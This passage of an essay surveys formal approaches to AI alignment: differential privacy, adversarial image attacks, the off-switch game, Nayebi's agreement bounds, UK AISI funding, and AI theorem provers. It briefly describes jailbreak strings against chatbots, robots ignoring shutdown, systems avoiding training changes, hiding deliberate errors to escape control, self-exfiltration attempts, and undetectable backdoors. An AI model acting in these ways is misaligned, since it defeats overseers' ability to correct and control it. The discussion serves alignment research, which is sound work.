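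The theory doesn't determine how large ε should be, and institutions sometimes choose large values. The bureau set a total of 19.61 for the census data that states use to draw electoral districts. Taken literally, this value lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. The bureau used a slightly relaxed version of the definition, and the real risk may be much lower than this worst case, but the guarantee alone is not very reassuring.

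In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The definition of differential privacy concerns only how much one example can affect training, which developers control. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the network learns, and nobody has to understand the finished weights.

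Few alignment questions are like this, because most depend on what the network does after training. A workable definition of alignment would probably also have to give up part of its original aim, as Dwork gave up Dalenius's standard. In privacy, that loss was mostly harmless, since the purpose of a survey about smoking is to learn about smokers. It is much less clear what a definition of alignment could safely leave out.

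### Tiny changes to pictures

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known 2014 example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

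Small changes to a picture can have a large effect on a classifier's output because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of typical size 0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who raises or lowers every value by 0.007, according to the sign of its weight, can change the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.

Researchers soon settled on a simple version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount and a defense succeeds if the classifier still answers correctly. A newcomer could learn this in a few minutes and test ideas on public image datasets, and thousands of papers followed.

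In 2018 Justin Gilmer and four colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had led the panda work, questioned whether the rules described any realistic attacker. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or try a different one. Neither has a reason to keep the changes invisible. The researchers wanted security papers to state the attacker's goals and abilities.

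Even under the simple rules, it was hard to tell whether a defense worked. Also in 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defenses that a leading conference had accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Most of these defenses had only made harmful changes harder for the usual attack programs to find, and better attacks still found them.

Theorists later proved that some defenses can't fail within a given distance. One method adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same answer comes up 99% of the time, no change of total length less than about 1.16 can alter the result. But a change of that length spread evenly over 150,000 pixel values moves each value by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

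This work had some lasting value, because researchers adapted its attack methods to language models and in 2023 found strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. But in a 2025 assessment, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr wrote that progress had been slow even on the toy problem of small changes, and that the field had moved on to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. They warned that another decade of work might produce little.

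The simple rules made the problem easy to share but did not make it useful for security. But they did let Athalye and his colleagues show that particular defenses had failed, which is much harder without a definition of failure.

### The off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell tried to model the relationship between a person and an AI system directly. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is.

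Suppose the robot calculates that its action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting is then worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human always makes the right choice, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting has the highest value, so a robot with this goal leaves the off switch alone.

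The result changes if people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 10q, which is more than 4 only if q is below 0.3. The robot in this example should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a robot that is 99% sure its action is good should wait only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. According to *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the lesson of the original game is that the robot has to be uncertain about the value of disabling its switch and has to treat the human's choices as evidence about that value.

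The game turned a vague worry about shutdown into a problem that any game theorist could study, with an answer that isn't obvious. But the robot in the game already has the human's interests as its goal, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The robot's beliefs also have to be sound. Ryan Carey later showed that the robot can have reason to ignore a shutdown command if its designers make a mistake about which goals the human might have. Nobody knows how to train a large neural network so that it reliably has this kind of uncertainty about what humans want.

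The off-switch game is a special case of a broader model that the same researchers developed, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot act over many steps. Both receive the person's reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. Nayebi notes that this model always has a best joint strategy, but that the strategy is hard to find when a task has as many possible states as real tasks do.

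### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi's own model is about how long a person and an AI system take to agree. It builds on a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two rational people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

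For example, suppose a hidden number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and Alice and Rob want to know the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice knows only whether the number is more than 2. Rob knows only whether it is 4. The number is in fact 1.

1. Alice says ½. She would have said this for either half, so Rob learns nothing.
2. Rob says ⅓, which tells Alice that the number isn't 4.
3. Alice says ½ again. If her number had been in the upper half, she would now know that it was 3 and would have said 0, so Rob rules out 3.
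4. Rob now says ½ too, and they agree.

Aaronson had shown earlier that two people who start with the same probabilities can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most about 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how many possible states the world has.

Nayebi drops the assumption of shared starting probabilities, because an AI system and its users can't be expected to have them for every task. For N agents and M tasks with at most D possible states each, the number of messages is then at most on the order of

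MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With two agents and one task, this is about D + 1/(ε²δ²). If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so agreement could take far too long. Nayebi also proves a lower bound that rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, reaching agreement takes exponentially longer.

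Nayebi intends the model as a best case, so any inefficiency in it is a warning for practice. This is a fair use of an impossibility result, and Nayebi recommends looking for ways around very large task spaces. But the bounds allow starting probabilities to differ in any way. Two people can plan a meal without discussing every possible state of the kitchen because they already share most of their expectations. A system trained on human writing may share many of those expectations too.

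Agreement also leaves out several parts of alignment. Alice and Rob could agree on an estimate that is badly wrong. They also cooperate, and each knows from the start which facts the other can tell apart. Nayebi represents hidden intentions as noise in the messages, but a deceptive system would choose its messages to mislead. Nayebi presents debate as a special case of the model, but in debate two opponents try to persuade a judge, while Nayebi's agents try to agree with each other.

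### The case for many small models

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team doesn't rely on one model. Its plan begins with a safety case sketch, an outline of an argument that a system is safe, with the gaps marked. For debate, according to UK AISI, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when they play it well.
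- The systems will behave much the same way once people use them.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Complexity theorists can work on the second claim without settling the others. The first needs learning theory, or some way to look inside the network, because a system might avoid trying certain behavior so that training can't change it. The team thinks most of its problems can be understood separately and worked on in parallel. It estimates that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment on the existing problems alone.

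In July 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, a fund to attract these people. The fund arranges its questions by discipline, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can go straight to a familiar subject. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and in February 2026 the fund awarded grants to 60 projects. By then governments, companies and charities had provided £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

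Some of the projects start from established ideas in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is how to use a system's memory to influence its behavior, since a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works for large models, theorists could make predictions about the method instead of studying each trained network separately.

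The applications show that many people from other fields are willing to work on alignment, at least when someone pays for it. It is too early to know how much the work will achieve. The institute first announced a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar program was unlikely that year, but that the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

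The solutions to small problems also have to fit together. Suppose a theorem guarantees that 99.99% of a system's answers are correct, so that about 100 in a million are wrong. Learning theory treats these errors as random, but the UK team warns that an advanced system might be able to choose where they occur. A hundred random mistakes in a large program may be ordinary bugs, but if the system chose them deliberately, they could give it a way to escape control. Someone who proved the theorem might think the job was finished when the next part of the argument needed a stronger result.

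Several members of the team have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to bring different kinds of alignment theory together in one organization. They argue that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly, since groups that talk every six months will have few chances to learn from one another if superintelligence is only a few years away. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding more than four times as large as the Alignment Project's, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution expects to share its work openly and make some grants to others, but it mainly wants experienced researchers, so it isn't an obvious place for a newcomer to start.

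### The case against easy problems

The UK team warns that people tend to choose problems because they are theoretically appealing or easy to test. The most important problems are hard to identify because their importance often depends on what everyone else is working on. Research on tiny changes to pictures that fool image classifiers is an extreme example, because a clear score and a public set of pictures made it easy to write more papers, whether or not they made any real system safer.

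Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, makes a more radical argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI system until it was solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they might release the system anyway. Work on highly legible problems may therefore do little good, or even harm, because it brings forward the release of advanced AI.

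Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved a legible problem, which will take six years. An illegible problem would take eight. If outside researchers help solve the legible problem in four years, the company releases the system with the illegible problem still unsolved and after people have had two fewer years to work on it.

This depends on leaders waiting. Companies compete, and one might release a system with a known, serious flaw to avoid falling behind. In that case, solving the legible problem early prevents harm. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thinks the larger danger is work on legible problems that makes the illegible ones worse. For instance, a training method that stops a system from saying alarming things might make dangerous aims harder to notice.

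Dai's distinction also differs from the one between formal and informal problems. The no-coincidence conjecture is formal, but no company is waiting for a proof before it releases a model. Anyone can understand the danger of a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon, though nobody has a complete formal definition of that danger. A theorem might also make an obscure danger legible. For example, a proof that certain backdoors are undetectable gives a policymaker a definite reason not to rely on inspection alone.

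The argument applies more strongly to the problems a formal model leaves out. Dai's list of examples, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions that competitors don't take. Dai describes many of the other problems as philosophical. A successful model of AI behavior could draw talented people away from such questions and give leaders the impression that people working on alignment have the whole problem under control.

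### Whether alignment has a common vocabulary

People often use the same words for different things, which makes a shared model harder to build. Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself to an outside computer and fails because its operator has blocked the connection. In the Alignment Project's terms, this is a success for AI control, which prevents harmful actions that a system may attempt, but a failure of alignment, which should stop the system from attempting them. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment more loosely, as steering systems to act as people intend, and includes methods that prevent unsafe behavior, which might cover blocking the connection. In Nayebi's model, alignment means agreement, so a system that sincerely agrees with its user about a fraud is aligned.

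Researchers disagree about some of the more technical terms too. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues separated outer alignment (whether the goal used in training matches what people want) from inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that goal). Many introductions now use these terms, but in 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the distinction turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, because a training goal doesn't have to describe what the finished system should want. In quantum computing, by contrast, Mermin objected only to the spelling of "qubit", and everybody knew what the word meant.

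Newcomers to alignment can learn from Dan Hendrycks's general textbook on AI safety, published in 2024, which covers machine learning, safety engineering, ethics, game theory and government policy. There are also online courses that combine research papers with blog posts. Both give a useful overview, but neither has a counterpart to Nielsen and Chuang's chapter on quantum circuits. A reader can't use the theorems in a chapter on game theory, for example, to work out what a trained network will do.

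A better textbook probably wouldn't give alignment a shared model. Nielsen and Chuang wrote their textbook just after quantum computing had settled its fundamental questions, and most of the terms they taught were already in use. Choosing one central model for an alignment textbook today would mean taking a side in a research dispute.

### When AI systems can prove the theorems

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s about the permanent, which is like the determinant of a matrix but without minus signs. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can calculate the determinant of a large matrix. The new proofs show that no circuits of polynomial size can calculate the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports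 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on the same day three computer scientists announced a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas.

Both problems had precise statements decades earlier, and nobody disputed what would count as a solution. When the circuit model appeared, it helped mainly by letting many more people prove theorems about quantum computers. An AI company can now run as many copies of a capable prover as it can afford. Persuading a newcomer from another field to spend a year on a well-stated problem therefore matters less, and finding a statement that would be useful for alignment if it were true matters more.

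Resolution's founders expect this to be difficult, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. When they started the organization in June 2026, they judged AI systems to be still worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems to prove, but they want AI systems to do much of the remaining work. Clark (2026) describes an example in *Import AI 478*. A researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for a computer-checked proof of a famous geometry theorem. The agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

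The theorem is about shapes that have sharp points or crossings, which also appear in neural networks. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, v and w, always outputs 0 when either weight is 0. On a graph of v against w, these settings form two crossing lines. Resolution uses a theory in which the geometry around such crossings helps explain what a network learns. Now that the theorem has been checked by computer, Resolution can extend parts of that theory automatically, but it still has to find out how well the theory describes large models.

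Fast provers can also quickly show that a definition doesn't work. Dwork showed that useful statistics can't meet Dalenius's standard of privacy almost 30 years after he proposed it. ARC spent about a person-year on its conjecture about estimation errors before an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Researchers could now propose a definition of safe behavior and ask AI systems to look for dangerous behavior that satisfies it. RESI plans to use AI tools to test definitions this way and to write and check proofs.

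The same tools could produce thousands of correct theorems about a model that describes no real system. Lean can check that a proof follows from a definition, but not that the definition fits a trained network or what people want from one. Resolution's founders accept that their theories will be toys in this sense and plan to combine them with experiments. They also expect that AI systems can eventually learn to choose definitions and problems well. People would then have to judge whether an AI system's definition leaves out something important, which may be hard if the system understands the subject better than they do.
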